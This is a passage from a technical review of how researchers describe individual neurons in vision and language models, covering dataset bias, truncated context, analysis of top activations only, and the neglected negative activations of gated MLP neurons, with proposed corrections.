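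The difference in labels is more likely to come from the contents of the two collections than from polysemantic units. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and a program that picks the best match among the available objects will seldom pick a rare one. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for polysemanticity and found that the label from one collection usually scored below NetDissect's threshold in the other.

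In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers therefore record an expert's neurons on a preselected set of tokens. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that these neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, neurons looked almost as selective when a clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting of the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

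### Missing context

Even with a well-chosen corpus, an analyst can misinterpret a neuron if they see too little of each text. OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL used 64-token excerpts, in which the average token has only about 32 others before it. If the model reads only the excerpt, a neuron that depends on earlier words may not fire. If the model reads the whole document and the researchers cut out an excerpt afterwards, the neuron may be firing in response to words they don't see.

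Some neurons depend on the wider text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies several in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method combines attention heads whose behaviour is fairly stable into a linear summary of the surrounding text, then uses the model's weights to find which neurons that summary would affect. It needs one sample text for calibration, and it can find neurons that did not fire on that text.

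Short excerpts would often hide what such a neuron responds to. Suppose a telling spelling, such as "colour", occurs independently at each token with a probability of 1%. About 53% of 64-token excerpts would then contain no such spelling, compared with 28% of 128-token excerpts and 0.6% of 512-token ones. An analyst with the short excerpts might see only ordinary prose about unrelated subjects and call the neuron polysemantic. Neuronpedia, a website with pages about the units of many models, includes pages based on 128-token excerpts from a single web corpus, so both problems can affect the same description.

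The text after a token also matters, as with Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron. The neuron cannot respond to the word "boat" before the model has read it, but it can respond to earlier words that make "boat" likely, and those vary widely. For example, "the fishermen pushed off in their" and "whatever floats your" are about different subjects, but "boat" completes both. A tool that displays only the preceding text omits this shared continuation. Cammarata's impression is that the neuron's seemingly unrelated activations almost always turn out to be of this kind.

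Showing the following words is an easy fix, but the word that comes next may not be the one the model predicted. The model's predictions and the words that the neuron's output vector promotes are more direct evidence. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes "John", but its automated description, which is based on when it fires, does not mention the name.

Extra context can also lead to a description too broad to be informative. On one Neuronpedia page, a language model describing an SAE feature received the token after each strong activation. The pairs included "Q" followed by a colon and "Sho" followed by "oting", and the model described the feature as detecting "beginnings of common phrases, names, or specific grammatical structures", which would cover a large part of English.

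### Ordinary text and unusual prompts

Tigges and colleagues reported that short descriptions could predict when neurons fire. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that such a result depends above all on which prompts and documents the researchers used. The reply argues that people want to interpret models in order to explain unexpected harmful behaviour and anticipate more of it. That behaviour tends to occur in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on familiar text has not yet passed the relevant test. The writer suggests that a description should at least tell researchers more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

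The post proposes five kinds of text for such a test: new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, random nonsense, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, documents that developers emphasise in training (such as system prompts), and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. For the first kind, researchers could invent a small random world, list some observations from it and ask the model to predict the next one.

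The post contains no experiment, so it provides no reason to think that the descriptions would fail on these texts. Its title is also stronger than its argument supports, because the network matters too. On the same images, Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 was far easier to interpret than the original. Some failures would also be more serious than others. Safety researchers need to know if a neuron takes on a new role during an attempt to bypass safeguards, but unpredictable firing on random nonsense may have little bearing on normal use.

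Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions to write new texts, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture something that holds beyond the original data. However, this test can only confirm that a neuron fires on texts that match its description. It would not detect a second role that appears only in unusual prompts.

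### Corrections

Researchers can avoid relying on a narrow corpus by recording the same neuron's activations on several corpora. They should rank the inputs within each corpus as well as overall, because the top of a combined list may come entirely from the corpus with the highest activations. They should also report activation levels alongside the examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends either choosing the probing dataset carefully or confirming a description on more than one dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using data similar to the model's training data. This is sensible for describing what a neuron normally does, but researchers who make claims about unusual prompts need to test the neuron on such prompts.

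A stricter test is to write the description from some corpora and score it on another that played no part in writing it. The description "questions about song meanings" would have failed at once on QNLI, where it covers none of the published top examples for neuron 221. The new corpus must contain enough text that matches the description, though. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how much data this takes. If researchers choose among $|C|$ candidate descriptions using $n$ randomly drawn inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured accuracy of every candidate lies within

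$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. Accuracy here is the share of inputs on which the description and the neuron agree. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.02. The margin is wider for precision, the share of matching inputs on which the neuron fires, because only the inputs that match the description count towards $n$. (Yan and colleagues call this share recall, since they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept.) If one input in a thousand matches, $n$ falls to 10 and the margin grows to 0.73, which is useless.

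Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a description is. They draw 100 new samples from the probing dataset, with replacement, and label the neuron again on each. They then keep the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A long list of labels suggests that the description is unstable, but a short list is only limited evidence of stability because every sample comes from the same dataset, a limitation the formula above shares. On Quora questions alone, for example, neuron 221 might well get the same song-related label nearly every time.

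To avoid errors from truncated context, researchers can run the model on whole documents and show text on both sides of the token where the neuron fires. They can also measure how much context the activation depends on by adding earlier text a little at a time until the activation stops changing. If it is still changing at 500 tokens, a description based on 64-token excerpts is unreliable.

Generated inputs can help show which feature activates a unit when several features always occur together in natural text. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, recommends testing an interpretation on data where the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. The Quora questions about songs, for instance, also contained nested quotation marks. Researchers could write questions about songs without quotation marks, and questions about other subjects with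 them, to see which activate the unit.

Texts written only to activate a neuron as strongly as possible are less informative because they may combine cues that never occur together in real documents, much as feature visualization does with pixels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that biased datasets can also produce misleading descriptions, even when every top example comes from real text. The most useful generated texts are near misses, which differ from a strongly activating example in one respect and should not activate the neuron if the description is right.

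## Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations

Even with varied texts and full context, a researcher can miss most of a neuron's activity by analysing only its strongest activations, which is a form of truncation. Truncation by rank keeps a fixed number or share of the inputs, those with the highest activations. OpenAI did this when it gave GPT-4 five excerpts out of 60,000. Truncation by threshold keeps every activation above a chosen value.

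Several tools for image networks look only at a neuron's strongest activations. MILAN, a small network that writes captions for neurons, uses the 15 images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match neurons with words, relies on the top 100. NetDissect sets a threshold for each neuron so that 0.5% of its activations, across all positions in all images, lie above it. It then treats those activations as 1 and the rest as 0, so it also ignores how much the activations above the threshold differ in strength.

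The practice continues with language models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026) bases each description on the ten highest-activating sentences. One of the baselines in *Circuit Insights* (2025) is a milder version that draws 15 inputs at random from the top 1,000. For the neuron that fires on 600 recipes and, more weakly, on 400 court rulings, this sample would include some rulings, but the top 100 would include none.

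### How much of the effect the top inputs carry

Truncation would do little harm if a neuron affected the network mainly through its strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and measured the change on each of 50,000 labelled photographs. The impact of channel $k$ on image $x$ is

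$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta \text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2},$$

where $\Delta \text{Acc}_k$ is the channel's contribution to accuracy on that image, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy, and $\Delta L_k$ is its contribution to the loss (the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers), as a fraction of the total loss. The impact is positive if the channel helps. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the channel's activation, averaged over all positions in the image, and calculated what share of the total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

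$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of images and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th highest activation. They call this quantity Top Impact, and it would equal $\beta$ if every image mattered equally.

| Images, strongest activations first | First layer | Last stage | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
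| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A description based on 15 images therefore covers about 0.25% of a channel's measured effect. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the effect is distributed quite evenly across inputs, but in their own figures the top 15 images have, on average, 8.6 times the effect of a typical image and about 19 times the effect of an image in the bottom half. The top images account for a small share of the total mainly because there are so few of them.

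The measure also favours this result because it adds up absolute effects. Suppose a channel has an effect of 100 on each of 15 images and an effect of 1 on each of the other 49,985. The top 15 then have a Top Impact of only 2.9%, even though the channel's effect on each of those images is a hundred times larger. If the small effects are harmful about as often as they are helpful, they would largely cancel in a signed sum, but here they accumulate.

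Zero ablation adds to the problem. A channel that usually has a small positive activation contributes a nearly constant amount to the output for every image, and setting it to zero removes that amount, which slightly changes every output. Replacing the activation with its average would keep the constant contribution and show how much the variation matters. Researchers would need to repeat the calculation this way before relying on the percentages.

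In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used a test that counts only changed predictions, so tiny effects on thousands of images cannot add up. They divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and masked one range at a time. They did this in the last layer of the network's feature extractor (La Rosa, 2024, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*).

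| Masked activations | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Range 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

The middle ranges clearly influence the classifier's decisions. However, masking the top 0.5% of activations changed as many predictions as masking entire ranges, which each contain a fifth of the non-zero activations on average, so a single strong activation probably matters much more than a single weak one. The test also lacks a negative control. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen activations would show how many predictions change just because the network is damaged.

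Both results come from image classifiers. In a language model, zeroing weak activations changes the average output surprisingly little. The section on removing weak activations covers this finding.

### What the weaker activations respond to

A neuron's weak activations matter for its description only if they occur on something different from its strong ones. Oikarinen and Weng found an example in the last stage of ResNet-50. The channel they call neuron 136 activates most strongly on pictures of snow and skiing, and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. Tools that look only at the top images miss the dogs. By contrast, neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, with different kinds of bird at different levels.

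Neuron 136 may be less mixed than it seems. The chart that shows it activating on dogs uses the dataset's category labels, and a photograph of a husky in the snow is labelled as a dog breed. Some of the "dog" activations could therefore be responses to snow in the background. Comparing the neuron's activations on dogs in snow and dogs on grass would show whether they are.

Mid-range activations can also reveal a shortcut that the network has learned. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to classify squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The six images that most strongly activated the output neuron for "square" were all large squares, and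 their positions did not reveal the shortcut.

The researchers then looked at six images near the point where the neuron's value crosses zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, where the network had learned to expect squares. Six images are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the reason applies to other neurons too. An obvious shape is enough to produce a high activation, so the influence of a weaker cue such as position becomes visible only when the shape is ambiguous.

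### Fitting a description to the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. One channel in ResNet-50 has the explanation

$$2.45 \times \text{decapod crustacean} + 1.30 \times \text{wind instrument} + 0.47.$$

It predicts an activation of 2.92 for a lobster, 1.77 for a flute and 0.47 for a picture of neither. CLIP-Dissect described the same channel as "lobster" and MILAN as "human hands".

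To find such a formula, the researchers use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate the probability that each of 8,438 concepts appears in each image. They then fit a regression that predicts the channel's activation from these probabilities on all the training images, with a penalty that gives most concepts a weight of zero. The resulting formula is still too long to read, so a search builds a shorter one. At each step, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that most improves the predictions on separate images. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation by at least 0.02. Explanations for the last stage of ResNet-50 have 4.7 concepts on average.

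On images not used for fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. The method also outperformed CLIP-Dissect on MLP neurons in the last block of ViT-B/16, an image transformer, scoring 0.35 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.17.

Some of this improvement comes from using several concepts instead of one. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods using one concept each. Linear explanations then scored 0.24 on ResNet-50, keeping about a quarter of their lead, and 0.30 on ViT-B/16, keeping about two-thirds. With the dataset's category labels in place of SigLIP's concepts, the one-concept version scored 0.18 on ResNet-50, slightly below CLIP-Dissect. For ResNet-50, it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from fitting the whole range of activations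 and how much from a better list of concepts.

The same researchers also asked people to judge which images contained the proposed concept, for 100 neurons in each network. When they combined the human ratings without using SigLIP, the average correlation with the activations was 0.16 for one-concept linear explanations, 0.14 for CLIP-Dissect, and 0.10 to 0.11 for three other methods. Two of those three use large language models to write detailed descriptions, which Oikarinen and colleagues suggest are too specific because they are based on the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

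Even the best linear explanations leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced real activations in ResNet-50 with predicted ones, the average ablation score was only 0.07 out of a possible 1. A linear explanation also cannot describe a neuron that fires on dogs only when there is snow, because a sum predicts that a picture with both concepts will activate the neuron more than a picture with either alone.

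### Describing each range separately

La Rosa and colleagues give each activation range its own description, which they call a clustered compositional explanation. They record a unit's activations at each position in a set of images whose objects, colours and scenes people have outlined and labelled. K-means sorts the non-zero activations into five clusters by strength. For each cluster, they then search for the combination of three labels, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, whose outlines best match the places where the activation falls in that range. They measure fit by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. A shortcut for ruling out poor candidates cut the number of formulas to check from about 40,000 to 129 per unit, and the time from an hour to under two minutes.

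In the last layer of ResNet18, unit 455 responds to streets, and the street settings become more specific as its activation rises. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges.

The average IoU rose from 0.08 for the top 0.5% of activations to 0.15 for the five ranges, but this increase is misleading. The weakest range had the highest IoU, 0.27, and the strongest had only 0.09. Labels for the weakest range were often combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which match almost every photograph, and the same few labels recurred for many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got such labels in every range. The search settles on these labels when activations are random, and the researchers call the ranges that receive them unspecialized.

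This negative control limits the case for describing every activation. In ResNet18, 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the second-weakest were unspecialized, compared with 1% or fewer of the other three. In DenseNet161, whose activations can be negative, the unspecialized ranges were concentrated in the middle, around zero, and only 5% of the ranges at either end were unspecialized. Dropping activations near zero therefore loses much less information about meaning than keeping only the top 0.5%.

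La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across their full range of activations. An earlier study that considered only the top activations found 31%. Having more labels to judge could explain part of the difference. If each of five labels had an independent 31% chance of combining unrelated concepts, 84% of units would have at least one such label. Every label also had to contain three concepts, even if fewer would have described the unit.

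Separate descriptions also predicted activations poorly in the comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues. With 15 concepts per unit, the descriptions scored 0.15 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.14 for the version that uses only top activations and 0.38 for linear explanations. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the labelled images lack many of the animal species that ResNet-50 distinguishes, and the linear method could use a much larger vocabulary.

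### Ranges in language models

NeuronLens, which Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, developed for language models, reverses the procedure. It starts with a known concept, such as sports news, and looks for the range of activations that goes with it. For each unit, the researchers calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its activations on texts about the concept, and assign the concept the range

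$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma].$$

If activations follow a normal distribution, this range covers almost 99% of them. To remove the concept, NeuronLens sets a unit to zero only when its activation falls in that range. The researchers compared this with setting the same units to zero on every input, using news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

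| Model and intervention | Accuracy lost on the target category | Accuracy lost on the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, whole units | 87 points | 16 points |
| GPT-2, ranges only | 85 points | 6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, whole units | 93 points | 66 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ranges only | 94 points | 48 points |

Range masking removed the target category as well as masking whole units did, and it did less damage to the other categories. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with range masking and to 12.8 with whole units masked. In one exception, GPT-2's confidence in the correct answer for the other categories fell slightly more with range masking.

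These results do not establish that each concept has its own range. Zeroing a unit only some of the time is a smaller intervention than always zeroing it. To show that the choice of range matters, Haider and colleagues would also need to mask equally many activations outside the concept's range. The ranges can also overlap heavily. If two concepts have the same spread and their means differ by one standard deviation, the range for the first contains 93% of the activations for the second. The share falls to 7% only when the means are about four standard deviations apart. Such overlap may be why Llama still lost 48 points on the categories that the researchers wanted to preserve.

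The units are coordinates of the hidden state near the end of the model, and the intervention affected 50% of them in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. Each coordinate is a sum of many contributions, which tends to produce the bell-shaped distributions that NeuronLens assumes. An MLP neuron is close to zero on most tokens, so its activations are unlikely to have that shape. The method may still work on MLP neurons, but researchers would have to choose the ranges differently.

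### Sampling across activation levels

The simplest correction for truncation is to include weaker activations among the examples, but the description depends on how those examples are chosen. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared ways of sampling examples for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Using only the top examples produced concise descriptions that missed many of the weaker activations. Random samples of a feature's activations produced broader descriptions that sometimes fit the top examples less well. Drawing equally from ten bands of activation strength could produce descriptions too vague to be useful.

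A language model asked for one theme covering both skiing and dogs may well answer "outdoor scenes". To avoid this, researchers can first describe each activation level separately, then merge two descriptions if the combined one predicts the activations at both levels as well as the originals did.

The boundaries between activation levels also matter, because weak firings usually far outnumber strong ones. Quartiles divide a neuron's firings into four groups of equal size. Suppose 10,000 firings follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The strongest will be close to 10, but three-quarters will be below 1.4. If we sample five examples from each quartile, 15 of the 20 will come from the bottom seventh of the range. Bands of equal width cover the strong activations better, but the highest bands may contain only a few examples.

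*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the describing model up to ten top examples and five more from each quartile of the non-zero activations. The test uses a second set of articles, with up to 50 activating examples from across the quartiles and 50 inactive ones. A harder version of the test uses inactive examples on which a similar feature fires.

Scoring needs a broad sample too, since a test on top examples alone measures only recall, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out. Because a purely random sample can easily miss a rare concept, Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling. They choose an input more often if it has an unusual activation and a cheap model expects it to contain the concept, and then correct for the uneven selection by weighting each input by

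$$\frac{\text{its probability in a uniform sample}}{\text{its probability in the actual sample}}.$$

This needed only one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to estimate the correlation over the whole dataset about as accurately. If no low-compute model is available, choosing inputs with probability proportional to the square of their standardised activation also works well.

Leaving out the weights can make a poor description look excellent. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of inputs, and a study tests 50 inputs on which it fires and 50 on which it doesn't. The description matches 45 of the first group and 2 of the second, so its precision in the sample is 96%. But each input in the first group should have a weight of 0.02 and each in the second a weight of 1.98, which lowers the precision to about 19%.

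Researchers should also report the score at each activation level, because a description can score well overall and still fail at one level. For the weakest level, they can run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the description scores no higher at that level than the one for the untrained copy, they have no evidence that those activations mean anything specific.

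## Ignoring negative activations

When researchers rank inputs by a neuron's strongest activations, they usually mean the most positive ones. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, for example, defines firing as having "large, positive activations". Ignoring negative activations did no harm in ReLU networks, but it hides part of what neurons do in most current language models.

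A ReLU neuron adds nothing to the residual stream when its dot product is negative, so it has only positive activations to study. GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, lets small negative values through, with a minimum of about −0.17. Swish, also called SiLU, has a minimum of about −0.28. Because a plain neuron's negative activations can never be large, the earlier researchers whom Gerstner and Schütze quote were roughly right, for plain neurons, to regard GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". But a gated neuron's second dot product can make its activation as strongly negative as positive.

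### The four sign combinations

The two dot products, $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, can each be positive or negative.

| Gate | Second dot product | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, often large | Adds $w_{\text{out}}$ |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, often large | Subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$ |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, usually small | Subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$ |
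| Negative | Negative | Positive, usually small | Adds $w_{\text{out}}$ |

The activations in the last two rows are small because Swish returns values near zero for negative inputs, but a large second dot product can still produce a large activation. If the gate's dot product is −1.28, Swish returns about −0.28. With a second dot product of −10, the activation is about +2.8, although the gate is nearly closed. This happens only when the gate's dot product is slightly negative. If it is −5, the same second dot product gives an activation of 0.33, and if it is −10, the activation is less than 0.01. Tigges and colleagues restored such double-negative activations in a pruned model to recover its reasoning, as the next section describes.

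An activation of +2.8 can also come from an open gate, for instance with a gate value of 3 and a second dot product just under 1. Texts from these two situations would appear side by side in a list of top examples. They may have little in common, because they align differently with the neuron's input vectors. An analyst who saw only the activations could easily call the neuron polysemantic.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also partly arbitrary. If we reverse both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$, every activation changes sign, but the neuron's contribution stays the same:

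$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,(-w_{\text{out}}) = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}.$$

Two networks that compute the same function could therefore get different descriptions from someone who looks only at positive activations. ReLU neurons don't have this symmetry.

### What the weights reveal about each sign

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by the cosine similarities between their three vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They count a similarity as substantial if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The shares below are for OLMo-7B, one of the 12 models they studied. Here, the main classes include the variants they call atypical.

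| Class | What the neuron does | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Strengthens a direction that both input vectors detect | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Strengthens the direction of $w_{\text{in}}$ when the gate is open | 35% |
| Depletion | Weakens a direction that both input vectors detect | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Weakens the direction of $w_{\text{in}}$ when the gate is open | 3.5% |
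| Proportional change | Strengthens or weakens the gate's direction, depending on the second dot product | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Adds or subtracts a direction unlike either input vector | 55% |

In a conditional enrichment neuron, negative activations have the opposite effect to positive ones. Suppose the gate opens when the model predicts a verb, and $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ both represent the word "review". If the residual stream already points towards "review", the activation is positive and the neuron pushes the stream further towards it. If the stream points away from "review", the activation is negative and the neuron pushes it further away. A slightly negative gate value reverses both effects. Real neurons follow this pattern only loosely, since the similarities between their weight vectors are usually well below 1.

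Ranking examples only by positive activation can miss the stronger and more informative half of a neuron, as it would for neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B. In a sample of 20 million tokens, this neuron's activations ranged from −6.14 to +2.67. Its negative activations promote the word "when", and its positive activations suppress it. One of the strongest negative activations came on "at" in a sentence that continued "as soon as".

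The output vector of neuron 9634 in layer 31 points away from "again", so its positive activations suppress that word, often at punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead". At the word "once", where "again" would be a plausible continuation, the gate is slightly negative and the second dot product is positive, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "again". Gerstner and Schütze believe this was the first demonstration that negative Swish values can play an important part in how transformers work.

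They chose six neurons with unusually clear effects on particular words, all from the last few layers, and did not ablate them. In five of the six, the largest positive activation exceeded the largest negative one in magnitude, usually by a wide margin. These cases show that informative negative activations exist, but not how common they are.

### Removing the negative side

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from an intervention. A pre-activation is the input to a neuron's nonlinear function. In a SwiGLU neuron, it is the gate's dot product. Kong and colleagues recorded pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculated their Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution. This is the average distance the values would have to move to form a bell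 curve. Neurons with a large Wasserstein distance, which they call Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different values to similar inputs.

In three models, they took the top 1% of neurons in each layer by this measure and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. They also zeroed the negative pre-activations of the lowest-scoring neurons, adding more neurons until perplexity rose as much as it had with the Wasserstein neurons. Matching that increase took 40% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

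The researchers tested the model's grammar with two collections of sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering many areas of grammar, while TSE has about 350,000 pairs covering three areas, including subject–verb agreement. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

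| Model and test | Unchanged | Wasserstein neurons (1%) | Perplexity-matched control | Random neurons (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

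On TSE, accuracy in Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, while both controls left it intact. The losses on BLiMP were much smaller, and in Qwen intervening on the Wasserstein neurons did only slightly more damage than the matched control. Perplexity doubled when the researchers extended the intervention to 2% of neurons in Llama and Mistral, or 5% in Qwen.

Kong and colleagues also ran eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension to see if the damage was specific to grammar. In Llama, the Wasserstein intervention lowered scores on these tests by an average of 4 percentage points and the matched control lowered them by 11, the reverse of the pattern for grammar. Mistral showed the same reversal, with losses of about 1 and 8 points. In Qwen, however, the losses were 2.0 and 1.7 points, so the claim that these neurons specialise in grammar is much weaker there.

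Negative values can carry information even in a plain neuron. Kong and colleagues examined a neuron in Pythia 1.4B and found the ten pairs of similar inputs that the neuron separated most. In eight of them, both pre-activations were negative, but by different amounts. GELU turns −0.75 into about −0.17 and −4 into almost exactly zero, so later layers can still distinguish such inputs. ReLU would turn both values into zero. Many of the pairs contrasted grammatical words, such as "for" and "the".

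For gated neurons, though, setting negative gate values to zero is not the same as removing negative activations. It removes everything in the last two rows of the table of sign combinations, including the positive activations that arise when both dot products are negative, but keeps the large negative activations that arise when the gate is open. The results for Llama, Mistral and Qwen therefore show only that a nearly closed gate can matter. Tigges and colleagues provide better evidence about large negative activations. They found that neurons in a Qwen model exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

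As in the ResNet-50 study, zeroing also removes any constant contribution a neuron makes. Replacing the negative Swish values with their average would preserve that contribution.

In another test, Kong and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative Swish values in the top 2% of neurons, and perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. But reversing a value changes it twice as much as zeroing it, and produces outputs that the neuron could never produce for those inputs, so the increase is weak evidence of how much information the negative side normally carries. Zeroing the positive side of the same neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative side, which suggests that researchers who studied positive values were at least studying the more important side.

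### The "John" neuron

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the fourth Gospel through its negative activations. Shone and Dunlap report that its gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron then subtracts its output vector, and the reversed vector represents "John".

Its positive activations must therefore come from a nearly closed gate, with both dot products negative. An analyst who collected only the most positive examples would see only these cases, and might find a theme in them. Even if that theme predicted the positive activations well, it would have nothing to do with the neuron's main effect. If the analyst then looked up the words that $w_{\text{out}}$ promotes, they would also get the direction of that effect wrong.

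Looking at the negative examples might not reveal the name, since a question about a password cracker has little in common with one about a Gospel until the model supplies the answer. The automated description that omits "John" is of the kind published for every neuron in this model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Shone and Dunlap found the connection by examining the output vector with the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

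### Describing each pole

The basic correction is to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles, and describe each one. Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons when estimating how many have one main function. Researchers should list the most positive and most negative examples separately, because the stronger pole could fill a single list ranked by absolute value. One OLMo-7B neuron that promotes "well", for example, reached +18.6 but only −3.7. Collecting both lists adds little work because it takes only one pass through the data. Gerstner and Schütze needed about 25 hours on one graphics card to do this for every neuron in OLMo-7B.

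A pole can still combine two situations, because the activation has the same sign when both dot products are reversed. The description should therefore also state whether the gate was open and what the neuron added to the residual stream. For the "again" neuron, such a record might look like this:

| Activation | Gate | Typical context | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, up to 5.1 | Open | Punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead" | Suppresses it |
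| Negative, down to −3.5 | Open | No obvious theme | Promotes it |
| Weakly negative | Slightly negative | Places where "again" would fit, such as "once" | Promotes it |

The output direction is easy to report for both poles. A common method multiplies $w_{\text{out}}$ by the matrix the model uses to score next tokens, which gives every token in the vocabulary a number. A positive activation promotes the tokens with the highest numbers, and a negative activation promotes those with the lowest. Printing only the top of this list omits the negative pole and saves no computation.

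Newer methods can still miss the sign of a neuron's activation. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weight vectors into components that each affect a small set of related words. The paper applies ROTATE to $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ but leaves out $w_{\text{in}}$, because the gate's mostly positive values made the analysis simpler. But when the gate is open, $w_{\text{in}}$ determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

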